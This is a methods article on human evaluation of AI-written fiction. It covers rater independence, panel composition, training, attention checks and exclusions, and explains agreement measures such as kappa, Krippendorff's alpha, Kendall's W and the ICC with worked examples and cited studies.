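Suppose that the chatbot's scores have the same error variance as a rater's, *s*², and that every rater settles on a score halfway between their own and the chatbot's. Each rater becomes more accurate, because their error variance falls to 0.5*s*². But half of that variance comes from the chatbot's error, which they all share, so their errors now correlate at 0.5. This makes the panel's average less accurate. With five raters, its error variance is 0.3*s*², compared with 0.2*s*² if they had all ignored the chatbot. With ten raters the gap is wider, at 0.275*s*² and 0.1*s*².

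A chatbot's opinion of the stories may be biased, because it may have written one of them or may prefer stories like its own. Raters may also see nothing wrong with asking for that opinion, particularly if the instructions only forbid talking to other raters. The instructions should therefore explicitly forbid using chatbots, even for summaries, because a summary can leave out the same detail for everyone. Researchers can also ask raters afterwards whether they used one, and make clear that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

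### What discussion is good for

Kaufman and colleagues point out that some expert panels vote separately and others confer until they agree. There are good reasons to confer, because discussion quickly reveals when a rater has misread the instructions. In the earlier example with five raters, it would soon show whether rater 5 had numbered the stories backwards. It can also reveal that a rater missed a fact the plot depends on, such as a line early in the locksmith story showing that she had the key all along.

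Discussion also brings out the reasons for readers' judgements, as it did in the focus groups that Asano and Bastos held after their ranking. Childress and Friedkin quote the sociologist Elizabeth Long, who found that talking helps book club members clarify their own opinions and take in other people's. Disagreement can also improve reading. In the second experiment that Daid describes, people who had seen one favourable and one unfavourable verdict paid closer attention to the story.

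In the formula, discussion can reduce each rater's error, *s*², while raising the correlation, *r*. If discussion raises *r* from 0 to 0.5 in a panel of five, *s*² has to fall to a third of its former value to offset the increase. Correcting a reversed ranking could easily reduce *s*² that much, but exchanging opinions about which story is more moving probably couldn't.

It isn't always clear what counts as an error, either. If three of five careful readers miss the line about the key, it may be too well hidden. Telling them about it makes their rankings better informed, but the rankings then no longer show how the story works on a first reading. A researcher who wants to know how ordinary readers respond should leave such misreadings uncorrected.

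### Separate rankings first, then discussion

The usual compromise is to collect separate rankings, store them where nobody can change them, and then let the raters talk. Afterwards each rater privately submits a second ranking, and the researchers report both. The book club study similarly collected private ratings before and after the meeting.

Suppose the three raters in the opening example discuss the night-bus and orchard sets, where only rater 3 put Elm first, and rater 3 then adopts rater 1's order for both. Elm's mean rank worsens from 2.78 to 3.33 and Cedar's stays at 3.33, so the apparent benefit of the outline disappears. Raters 1 and 3 now agree on 17 of 18 pairs instead of 11.

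In the first table, one reader in three strongly preferred two of the outlined stories. Anyone who saw only the second table would miss this and conclude that the panel was nearly unanimous and that outlines don't help. The second table deserves more trust if rater 3 changed their ranking because they had missed a crucial scene. If they were deferring to a more experienced colleague, the first table deserves more trust, because the change only removed a dissenting view from the data. Raters should therefore write down a reason for every change.

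The discussion has to wait until everyone has ranked every set. If the raters talk after the first set, they take each other's opinions into the next one. One of them may also mention that a certain kind of story always ends at sunrise, and the whole panel then learns to recognise the system that wrote it. For the same reason, the key stays closed until the second rankings are in.

Researchers should decide in advance which ranking is the main result. For a contest between systems, this should normally be the first ranking, because only those judgements are independent. Measures of agreement should also be calculated from the first ranking. Researchers can correct an obvious slip in it, such as numbering the stories backwards, if the rater confirms the mistake and the report mentions the change, but changes of taste should be recorded only in the second ranking.

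## Who the raters are and what training does

Raters who judge alone still bring their own reading history, so researchers have to decide whose judgement they want before recruiting. To find out which system writes stories that a literary magazine might print, they need professional writers and editors. For crime fiction, people who read a crime novel every week may be a better choice, because they know which twists are overused. A company that wants stories for an app anyone can download needs raters from the general public. These panels can pick different winners from the same stories, and none is more correct than the others.

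### Trained readers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same texts to 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and to 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies.

The 28 writers also wrote the human texts, excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. This gave 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. For another 90 pairs, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each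 of 30 living authors.

Readers saw each pair blind, with order and left-right placement randomised every time. They chose the better-written excerpt or, when shown a passage by the real author alongside the pair, the excerpt closer to that author's style. Nobody judged their own writing. The table shows the results of the 10,920 choices.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
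|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, those odds are 74 ÷ 26 = 2.85 and 26 ÷ 74 = 0.35, so the ratio is about 8.1. The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned text, and reversing this calculation gives those for prompted text. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' ratios for prompted text as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but these readers chose the human excerpt between two and three times as often as the AI one.

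With the prompted excerpts, trained readers clearly preferred the quality of the human writing, while general readers leaned towards the AI. Each pair had three trained readers and 19 general ones, so pooling all their votes would give AI about 53% and hide the trained readers' opinion almost completely. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz of more than 86,000 readers, 54% of whom preferred the AI text, close to their own result for general readers.

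The trained readers may have favoured the prose their programmes teach, since people from those programmes wrote all the human excerpts. But they still preferred the fine-tuned AI, strongly on style and narrowly on quality, where the margin of error puts their preference between about 52% and 63%. Newer models have replaced all three that were tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI writing today. The gap between the two groups of readers is more useful to anyone choosing a panel.

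Trained readers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was .41 for trained readers and .08 for general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the fine-tuned excerpts, it was .67 and .12. The fine-tuned set covered fewer authors and only one model, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason agreement was higher.

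A large panel can partly make up for low agreement. Kappa for a two-way choice behaves much like the average correlation between raters, so the earlier formula for panel reliability allows a rough comparison. It gives about .68 for three trained readers and .62 for 19 general readers. Enough general readers can produce a fairly stable result, but it reflects only the judgments of general readers.

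Chakrabarty and colleagues report that trained readers penalised text that looked like AI writing, while general readers did not. They ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted pairs, a one-point rise in the detection score cut a trained reader's odds of choosing an excerpt by a factor of 6.3 on style and about 7.5 on quality.

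This finding adds less than it seems to, because when a detector separates human and AI texts almost perfectly, a high score nearly amounts to AI authorship. The two factors are also close to the inverses of the trained readers' odds ratios (1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.3 and 1 ÷ 0.13 = 7.7). Cliché density, which the researchers measured separately, accounted for only 16.4% of the effect, so most of the trained readers' evident dislike of the prompted excerpts remains unexplained.

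### Experts and novices on short stories

Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, found a milder split between experts and novices over stories written by students. The students had ten minutes to write a story titled "2305" or "execution". Ten published writers, most with graduate degrees in writing or English, and 106 college students rated 203 of these stories for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .71, compared with only .22 in the earlier poetry study by Kaufman and colleagues. The researchers suggest that novices judge fiction better than poetry because they read more of it.

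The experts also agreed with each other much more than the students did. Both panels had a coefficient alpha of about .92, but the student panel was more than ten times as large. With ten students, alpha would have been .53. The average correlation between two raters works out to about .55 for experts and .10 for students.

It is tempting to blame the imperfect match between the groups on noise in the students' ratings. The standard correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

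.71 ÷ √(.924 × .925) = .77

Even with panels of unlimited size, the two groups' ratings would therefore correlate at only about .77, so experts and students genuinely differed over some of the stories. A small student panel would add noise to that difference, and by the same reasoning, the ratings of ten students would correlate with the experts' at only about .54.

Researchers who can't recruit professionals often use people with some experience, such as writing students. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reviewed comparisons of this kind and concluded that these "quasi-experts" may be a reasonable compromise, while novices may be poor judges of creativity.

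*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) found that experts rated human stories as more creative than AI stories, while non-experts did the reverse. Sixty people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". On a five-point creativity scale, experts gave the human stories 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33, while non-experts gave the human stories 2.45 and the AI stories 3.65.

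The researchers then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in content from the others on the same words. Non-experts gave higher scores to stories that used more distinct words, and lower scores to more unusual stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that an elaborate vocabulary can look like creativity to untrained readers.

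That may be right, but the two groups also differed in how many stories they read. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, and each of them read all 431 stories. The 96 non-experts read about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and a reader has to read many of those stories before the repetition becomes irritating. Some of what looks like expert taste may come from having read hundreds of similar stories.

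The rating wasn't effectively blind either, since experts correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a story 94% of the time, and non-experts 81%. The AI stories were also longer and more alike, so any group that favoured human stories, for whatever reason, would appear to reward originality. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of stories and check whether the features still predict the ratings among AI stories alone.

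### How researchers train raters

Training can begin with an entry test. Candidates might criticise a sample story, and the researchers turn away anyone who can't support their criticism with something in the text. Instructions then explain what to compare, how to record a tie and what to do with a story that breaks off. Worked examples show raters a few stories with a judgement and the reasons for it. Raters then practise on stories that don't count towards the result, and get feedback on how their answers compare with a reference answer or with the other raters' answers. This practice is called calibration and is meant to align how raters use the criteria.

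Creativity researchers who follow the consensual assessment technique leave out nearly all of this, so that a psychologist's theory of creativity doesn't influence the judgement.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) hired 11 evaluators through a professional service for WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, in English and Chinese, described in *Beyond Correctness*. Each evaluator had to critique sample texts using the researchers' scoring guide and answer a questionnaire about genres. The evaluators then had eight hours of training, in which they studied the guide, rated 50 practice examples and discussed their disagreements as a group. The researchers measured the evaluators' agreement at the end, but the paper doesn't give the figure.

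The guide has four levels, from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). A 2 is like a solid but ordinary university essay, and a 1 is like a middle-school pupil's work. The guide also lists faults, such as starting every paragraph with a subheading or using "quantum" outside science. For fiction, one criterion is whether the author shows things through action and dialogue instead of telling the reader about them.

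Three evaluators scored each text independently. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of the three put the same text ahead, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference. Even three evaluators choosing at random would always produce a majority, so a pair could fail the two-out-of-three rule only if someone gave both texts the same score. Even after the check on length, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

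Short training sessions can change what raters notice without making them much better at the task. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of training with no training. Raters had to tell whether a person or GPT-3, then a leading model, had written a text. This task differs from judging quality, but it has right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. These are the results for stories, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance-level agreement.

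| Training | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | .03 |
| Longer instructions | 50% | .11 |
| Three practice texts with feedback | 57% | .06 |
| Three practice pairs with feedback | 56% | .07 |

Raters who received longer instructions agreed with each other the most, but they were no more accurate than random guessing. All the agreement figures are so low that the differences between them may be due to chance. Practice texts had a clearer effect on the reasons raters gave across stories, news and recipes. Half of these reasons concerned content, up from a quarter, and fewer concerned spelling, grammar and style.

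### Correcting mistakes or teaching taste

Training can help because some disagreement comes from mistakes. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), three English teachers scored 400 short story fragments, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early language model. Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of their sharpest disagreements, and scored those fragments again before talking. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier score because of a simple lapse. In other cases, a teacher had missed a reference, or the two disagreed about whether slang counts as bad grammar. All three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, which they could have done with practice stories before the scores counted.

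The argument against training is that it can also produce agreement by teaching raters what the researchers like. Suppose 60% of raters choose a plain story over an ornate one before training, and 90% do afterward. The chance that two raters agree rises from 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

Agreement could have risen from 60% to 90% in either of two ways. Perhaps 90% of readers preferred the plain story all along, but before training three in eight misread the form and marked their favourite last, which would give 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% = 60%. Or perhaps 60% was the readers' real opinion, and the trainers then told them that good writers show and don't tell. The rise is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from agreement alone whether the training helped.

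Comparing differently trained panels could show what training does. Researchers would randomly assign similar people to four groups and have them all judge the same new stories. The first group gets no training. The second learns only how to do the task. Its members practise with the form, confirm in words which story they put first and answer questions about the plot, but hear nothing about what makes fiction good. The third gets one research team's full training, and the fourth gets full training from another team with different tastes.

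| What researchers would compare | If training corrects mistakes | If training teaches taste |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a fully trained panel | Rises | Rises |
| Full training and task practice alone | Similar rankings | Different rankings |
| The two teams' panels | Similar rankings | Each follows its trainers |

In the example, task practice alone would raise the share choosing the plain story from 60% to 90% if the form was the problem, but leave it at 60% if readers really were divided. Real training probably does some of both, and the gaps between the groups would show how much of each.

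Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran made part of this comparison in an earlier study, which Kaufman, Baer and Cole discuss. They trained five people with psychology backgrounds by showing them how artists had rated other drawings. The trainees' ratings of 20 new drawings correlated at .87 to .90 with those of five artists. This training at least passed on artists' taste rather than the researchers'. But the study had no untrained group, so the trainees might have matched the artists nearly as well without training.

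WritingPreferenceBench has no untrained group either, and other researchers now use its preferences as a standard. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the trained evaluators' preference 53% of the time, or 57% when it also received scoring criteria. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max matched it 59% of the time with or without the criteria. The models may be bad at judging prose, or they may not share the taste of 11 people who had eight hours of training. An untrained panel's choices on the same pairs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

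Training raters' taste is legitimate when researchers want to apply a particular standard. A magazine that wants stories in its house style should train raters in that style and say so. But when a study is meant to find out which system readers prefer, the same training could decide the result. If one system often uses the word "quantum", a guide that lists the word as a fault puts that system at a disadvantage before the rating starts.

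Training for such a contest is safer if it teaches raters the task without trying to change their taste. The practice stories should come from systems that aren't competing, because raters who practise on competitors' stories may learn to recognise those systems' style. Publishing the training materials lets readers judge how much they reflect the taste of the people who wrote them.

### Attention checks, pay and exclusions

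Training doesn't help if raters don't read the stories, and this was a serious problem when story researchers relied on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Karpinska and colleagues paid workers there $0.20 to score a fragment of up to 150 words. The site overstated how long workers spent on each task because they opened several at once. One worker who seemed to take six minutes per story took a median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. When the researchers removed everyone with a median under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of their ratings on average.

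Screening workers by their record hardly helped, because employers on the site rarely reject work. By one estimate, 95% of workers had an approval rate of at least 98%. Even workers who met all the requirements gave GPT-2's rambling fragments much the same scores as human-written ones when they scored the two kinds separately. The teachers, scoring the same way, rated the human-written fragments clearly higher for coherence, relevance and enjoyment.

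Workers did notice the difference when they saw a human and a GPT-2 fragment for the same prompt together, giving the human fragments an average relevance score of 3.49 and GPT-2's 2.70. Seeing both evidently helped them calibrate their scores, which supports ranking stories in sets.

Paying raters by the story rewards haste. At $0.20 each, a worker who spends 50 seconds on a fragment earns about $14 an hour, while one who spends 13 seconds earns about $55. Careful raters needn't cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues spent $144 to have workers score 200 stories and $187.50 to have the teachers do it. Basing the fee on how long a careful reader takes in a trial run, and limiting how many stories one person can judge, removes most of the incentive to rush.

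An attention check is a question that anyone who read the story can answer. For *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), the researchers showed workers the criteria and some examples before they scored stories, and threw out the responses of those who failed a check built into each task. Such checks can also show that a whole panel is unreliable. According to *COMPASS* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues hid one test question among 11 in a 2019 study of story passages, and average workers did little better on it than random guessing. A good check covers the middle of the story, since people who skim usually read the beginning and the end.

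Chakrabarty and colleagues required readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences. They flagged people whose reasons were generic or contradicted their choice, screened the explanations for AI-written text, and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The 30-second minimum is very lenient, because two 450-word excerpts take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone could skip most of both excerpts and still meet it.

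Every exclusion also changes who the panel represents. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 people, or 18.6% of their participants, partly for vague or very short explanations. Some of them may have read carefully but explained themselves poorly. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study all had a college degree and a perfect record on Prolific, so they were not representative of the public.

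Researchers should therefore set exclusion rules in advance, and report how many raters they removed and whether including those raters changes the result. The rules should concern how people did the task, such as their reading time or their answers about the plot. Disagreeing with the other raters is not a good reason for exclusion. In the opening example, dropping rater 3 as an outlier would raise the average agreement from 59% of story pairs to 78%, but might discard a real difference of taste.

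## How agreement is calculated

On average, any two of the three raters in the opening example put 59% of story pairs in the same order. Random choices would match about 50% of the time, so the raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Statisticians have many measures of agreement, and two of them can give very different numbers for the same judgements because some measure how closely individual raters match and others measure how reliable the panel's average is.

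### Percentage agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the number of judgements on which two raters match, divided by the number they both made. For rankings, the easiest method is to count the pairs of stories that both raters put in the same order. In the earlier five-rater table, rater 1 ranked the stories in the order ABCD, rater 2 ACBD, rater 3 BACD, rater 4 ABDC and rater 5 DCBA. Raters 1 and 2 differ only over B and C, so they match on five of the six story pairs, while raters 1 and 5 match on none. Across all ten pairs of raters, 30 of the 60 comparisons match, or 50%, which is what coin tosses would give on average. Without rater 5, the raters match on 27 of 36 comparisons, or 75%.

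How often two raters would agree by chance depends on what they are asked. If both guess, they will agree on the better of two stories half the time, on the best of four a quarter of the time, and on the full order of four one time in 24. Agreement of 60% is therefore weak evidence of shared taste when raters choose between two stories, but strong evidence when it measures how often they put four stories in the same order.

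Some researchers also count near misses as agreement. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that this inflates the figure when a scale has few points. It would do the same to rankings of four stories, because two raters who each place a story at random put it in the same or neighbouring places 62.5% of the time.

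Stemler also distinguishes two kinds of agreement, consensus and consistency. Raters reach consensus if they give a story the same score. They are consistent if their scores rise and fall together. If one rater always scores two points lower than the other, they have 0% agreement but a perfect correlation. This distinction doesn't apply to rankings, because every rater assigns the same set of ranks, but researchers who collect scores must decide which kind of agreement they need.

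### Kappa for choices and scores

Cohen's kappa takes the agreement that two raters reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgements on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater chose each answer. Suppose two raters choose between Ash's and Birch's stories for 100 prompts and agree on 70, so pₒ is 0.7. Rater 1 picked Ash 60 times and rater 2 picked Ash 50 times. By chance, both would pick Ash in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both would pick Birch in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. Kappa is negative if the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

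To calculate agreement, researchers have to label the answers "Ash" and "Birch", or use the story codes, rather than "first" and "second". If they shuffled the order separately for each rater, two people who both preferred Ash's story may have clicked on different sides of the screen.

If the study allows ties, "no difference" becomes a third answer. Ordinary kappa then counts a tie against a vote for Ash as a complete disagreement, just as bad as Birch against Ash. Weighted kappa makes some disagreements cost more than others:

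weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

For scores, researchers usually square the difference between the two raters' scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement of 1 and a 2 against a 5 counts as 9. For choices that allow ties, they could number the answers −1, 0 and 1. Both versions of kappa compare only two raters and leave out any story that just one of them judged.

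Fleiss' kappa extends the unweighted version to larger panels. For each item, it uses the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Five raters make ten pairs. If they split 5–0, all ten pairs agree; if they split 4–1, six agree; and if they split 3–2, four agree. In general, when nⱼ of m raters choose answer j,

agreement on the item = sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) ÷ (m(m − 1))

Suppose five raters each compare ten pairs of stories, splitting 5–0 on four pairs, 4–1 on four and 3–2 on two. The average agreement is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = .72. The chance level is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If Ash and Birch each received half of all the votes, the chance level is 0.5² + 0.5² = .50, and Fleiss' kappa is .22 ÷ .50 = .44. The raters can differ from item to item, but the standard version requires the same number of raters for every item. Unweighted kappa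 is a poor choice for scores or ranks because it treats a disagreement between second and third place the same as one between first and last.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, several kinds of data and missing judgements. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two raters' values for the same story. Dₑ is the average difference between any two values in the data, whichever stories they belong to. Alpha is 0 when Dₒ equals Dₑ, meaning that two raters' values for the same story differ as much, on average, as two values drawn at random.

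The researcher chooses how alpha measures the difference between two values. For unordered answers, the values either match or they don't. For interval data, where every step on the scale is the same size, alpha squares the difference between the values, as in weighted kappa. For ordered data, alpha counts all the scores in the data that fall between the two values, adds half of the scores at each of the two values, and squares the total. Scores of 4 and 5 are therefore close together if hardly anyone gave either, and the step from 2 to 3 is large if half of all the scores were 3s.

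Krippendorff works through an example with four observers and twelve items in which 7 of the 48 values are missing. An item with three values still counts, but less than one with four. The twelfth item has only one value, which can't be compared with anything, so the calculation omits it. Alpha is .743 if the values are treated as unordered names, .815 if they are treated as ranks and .849 if they are treated as interval scores. Researchers need to say which version they used, particularly since some software applies interval differences to ordered data unless the user changes the setting.

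Krippendorff's alpha suits studies in which each rater judges only some of the items. In *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians ranked AI-written counselling dialogues, and two of them judged each item. Cohen's kappa would have required a separate calculation for every pair of clinicians. Alpha gave a single figure of .70 for all four.

For a single small set of rankings, alpha is slightly too high. Five raters who rank four stories at random have an expected alpha of .05, because Dₑ doesn't account for each rater using every rank exactly once. The excess shrinks towards zero as the number of story sets grows.

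Krippendorff's alpha is easy to confuse with Cronbach's alpha (also called coefficient alpha), which creativity researchers report. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely individual raters agree and doesn't rise just because the panel is larger.

### Correlations between two rankings

Spearman's correlation uses the distance *d* between the two ranks that a story received:

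Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of stories. Kendall's correlation, or tau, uses pairs of stories instead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ (all pairs)

Both run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones and average 0 for random rankings. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the percentage agreement, expressed as a proportion, minus 1. The five raters' 50% agreement therefore gives a mean tau of 0, and the 75% agreement without rater 5 gives a mean of .50.

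Spearman's correlation gives more weight than tau to large differences in where two raters place a story. Raters 2 and 3 disagree on the order of two pairs of stories, and so do raters 3 and 4, so tau is .33 in both cases. Spearman's correlation is .40 for raters 2 and 3, because rater 2 put story B third and rater 3 put it first. It is .60 for raters 3 and 4, who never differ by more than one place. Tau is easier to explain to readers, but Spearman's correlation has a simple link to the measure for whole panels described below.

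When stories are tied, a computer calculates Spearman's correlation as an ordinary correlation between the averaged ranks. For tau, the usual version with ties is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

C is the number of pairs the two raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied by rater 1 and rater 2. If rater 1 had tied stories B and C, five pairs would be in the same order, none would be reversed and one would be tied. Tau-b would then be 5 ÷ √(5 × 6) = .91, compared with .67 without the tie. A story that only one rater ranked has to be left out of either correlation.

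### Kendall's W on the five-rater table

Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole panel. The calculation starts by adding up the ranks each story received. If the raters agree, some stories get low ranks from everyone and others get high ranks, so the sums differ widely. Disagreement brings the sums closer together because each story gets a mix of high and low ranks.

In the five-rater table the rank sums are 9, 11, 14 and 16, with an average of 12.5. Their distances from that average are −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The squares of these distances add up to

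S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 29

Five identical rankings would give sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20, for which S is 125. W is the observed S divided by this maximum, so it is 29 ÷ 125 = .232. For m raters and n stories, the formula is

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Without rater 5, the sums are 5, 8, 12 and 15, S is 58, the maximum is 80 and W is .725.

W runs from 0 to 1, but its expected value for m raters who rank at random is 1 ÷ m. Each random rank has a variance of (n² − 1) ÷ 12, so the sum of m independent ranks has m times that variance. Adding up over n stories gives an expected S of mn(n² − 1) ÷ 12, and putting this into the formula for W gives 1 ÷ m. Two raters who rank at random therefore average .50, three average .33 and five average .20, so the five-rater table's W of .232 is close to chance.

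To remove this baseline, researchers can convert W to the average Spearman correlation across all pairs of raters:

mean Spearman = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

This is (1.16 − 1) ÷ 4 = .04 for the full table and (2.9 − 1) ÷ 3 = .63 without rater 5.

| | All five raters | Without rater 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Story pairs in the same order | 50% | 75% |
| Mean tau | 0 | .50 |
| Kendall's W | .232 | .725 |
| W expected by chance | .200 | .250 |
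| Mean Spearman correlation | .04 | .63 |
| Combined order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The combined order is the same both times, so a reader who saw only the final ranking couldn't tell whether it came from four people who broadly agreed or five who barely agreed.

Ties lower the largest possible S, so W needs a correction. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, in which people ranked five translations of each passage, prints the corrected formula. As *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) gives it,

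W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

where T adds up t³ − t for every group of t tied items in each ranking. If rater 1 had tied B and C, T would be 2³ − 2 = 6, and the correction would raise W from .212 to .216.

The correction for ties can't make up for too many of them. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three people ranked prompts by how real they seemed, and 83% of their rankings contained ties. The corrected W was .21, which is below the .33 that three random rankings give on average. W may have been undefined for some sets, because its numerator and denominator are both zero when every rater ties everything. An average over many sets then depends on whether the software skips such sets or counts them as zero.

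W also requires every rater to rank the same stories. A study with several story sets should calculate W for each set and then average the results. In the opening example, W is .78 for the locksmith stories, .29 for the night-bus stories and .38 for the orchard stories. The average is .48, with a chance level of .33, and the mean Spearman correlation is .22. Adding up each system's ranks across sets before calculating W would instead measure whether the raters prefer the same systems overall. Two raters could disagree about most individual stories and still both give Birch the best average.

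### The Friedman test and bootstrap intervals

Researchers use the Friedman test to estimate how often random rankings would produce a W at least as large as the one they found. They compare the test statistic, m(n − 1)W, with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five-rater table, the statistic is 5 × 3 × .232 = 3.48. Random rankings would give a value at least that large about 32% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the raters agreed. Without rater 5, the statistic is 8.7 and the probability is about 3%. The chi-square distribution is a rough approximation for so few raters and stories. A computer can instead shuffle every rater's ranking thousands of times and count how often W is at least as large as the observed value.

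The 3% would be misleading if the researchers had removed rater 5 for disagreeing with the others, because removing dissenters raises W even when everyone ranks at random.

A significant result doesn't mean that raters agree closely. Suppose 100 raters have the same mean Spearman correlation as the five, .04. W is then only .05, but the test statistic is about 15, and random rankings would produce a value at least that large about 0.2% of the time. The larger panel shows some shared preference, although its members still agree very little on average. Reports should give W or the mean correlation alongside the probability.

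A bootstrap interval shows how much an agreement figure might change with other stories. The computer draws story sets at random from those in the study, putting each one back, until it has drawn as many as the study had. Some sets may therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The computer calculates the agreement for this new collection, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

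The opening example has only three sets, with mean Spearman correlations of .67, −.07 and .07. The computer will draw the locksmith set three times in one of every 27 collections, or 3.7%, and the night-bus set equally often. Both percentages exceed the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval covers the full range from −.07 to .67. Three sets are too few to estimate the agreement precisely.

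Researchers can draw raters in the same way, to see what results another panel might have given, but they should leave out comparisons between copies of the same person. The computer will often draw the same rater twice, and a rater always agrees perfectly with their own copy. With those comparisons included, the mean correlation for the five-rater table would average .23 instead of .04.

### Scores from one rater and from the whole panel

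For scores, the intraclass correlation, or ICC, gives the share of the variation that comes from real differences between stories. Let Vₛ be the variance between stories and Vₑ the variance from everything else, such as mood, taste and carelessness. Then

ICC for one rater = Vₛ ÷ (Vₛ + Vₑ)

ICC for the mean of k raters = Vₛ ÷ (Vₛ + Vₑ ÷ k)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, labelled with two numbers in brackets. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which different people may have scored each story. ICC(2,1) is for a panel in which everyone scored every story, and it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. ICC(3,1) is for the same design but ignores those differences. If the second number is larger than 1, the figure is the reliability of the average score from that many raters.

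The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier to calculate panel sizes for poets and students, links the figure for one rater to the figure for the mean of several. If the figure for one rater is .30, the figure for the mean of five is 5 × .30 ÷ (1 + 4 × .30) = .68. The same scores can therefore be correctly reported as an unimpressive .30 or a respectable .68. The .30 describes how well one reader's scores would predict another's, and the .68 describes how well the panel's averages would match those of another five such readers. If the figure for one rater is .30, a panel would need ten raters to reach .80.

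The formula also works for ranks, with the mean Spearman correlation as the reliability of a single rater. In the five-rater table, the reliability of the mean ranks is .17. Removing rater 5 raises it to .87, even though the panel is smaller.

*A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) reports a W of .61 and an ICC(1,1) of .49 for five people's ratings of generated stories. The two figures indicate similar levels of agreement, because a W of .61 from five raters corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of .51, almost the same as the ICC. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the five raters' scores would have a reliability of about .83.

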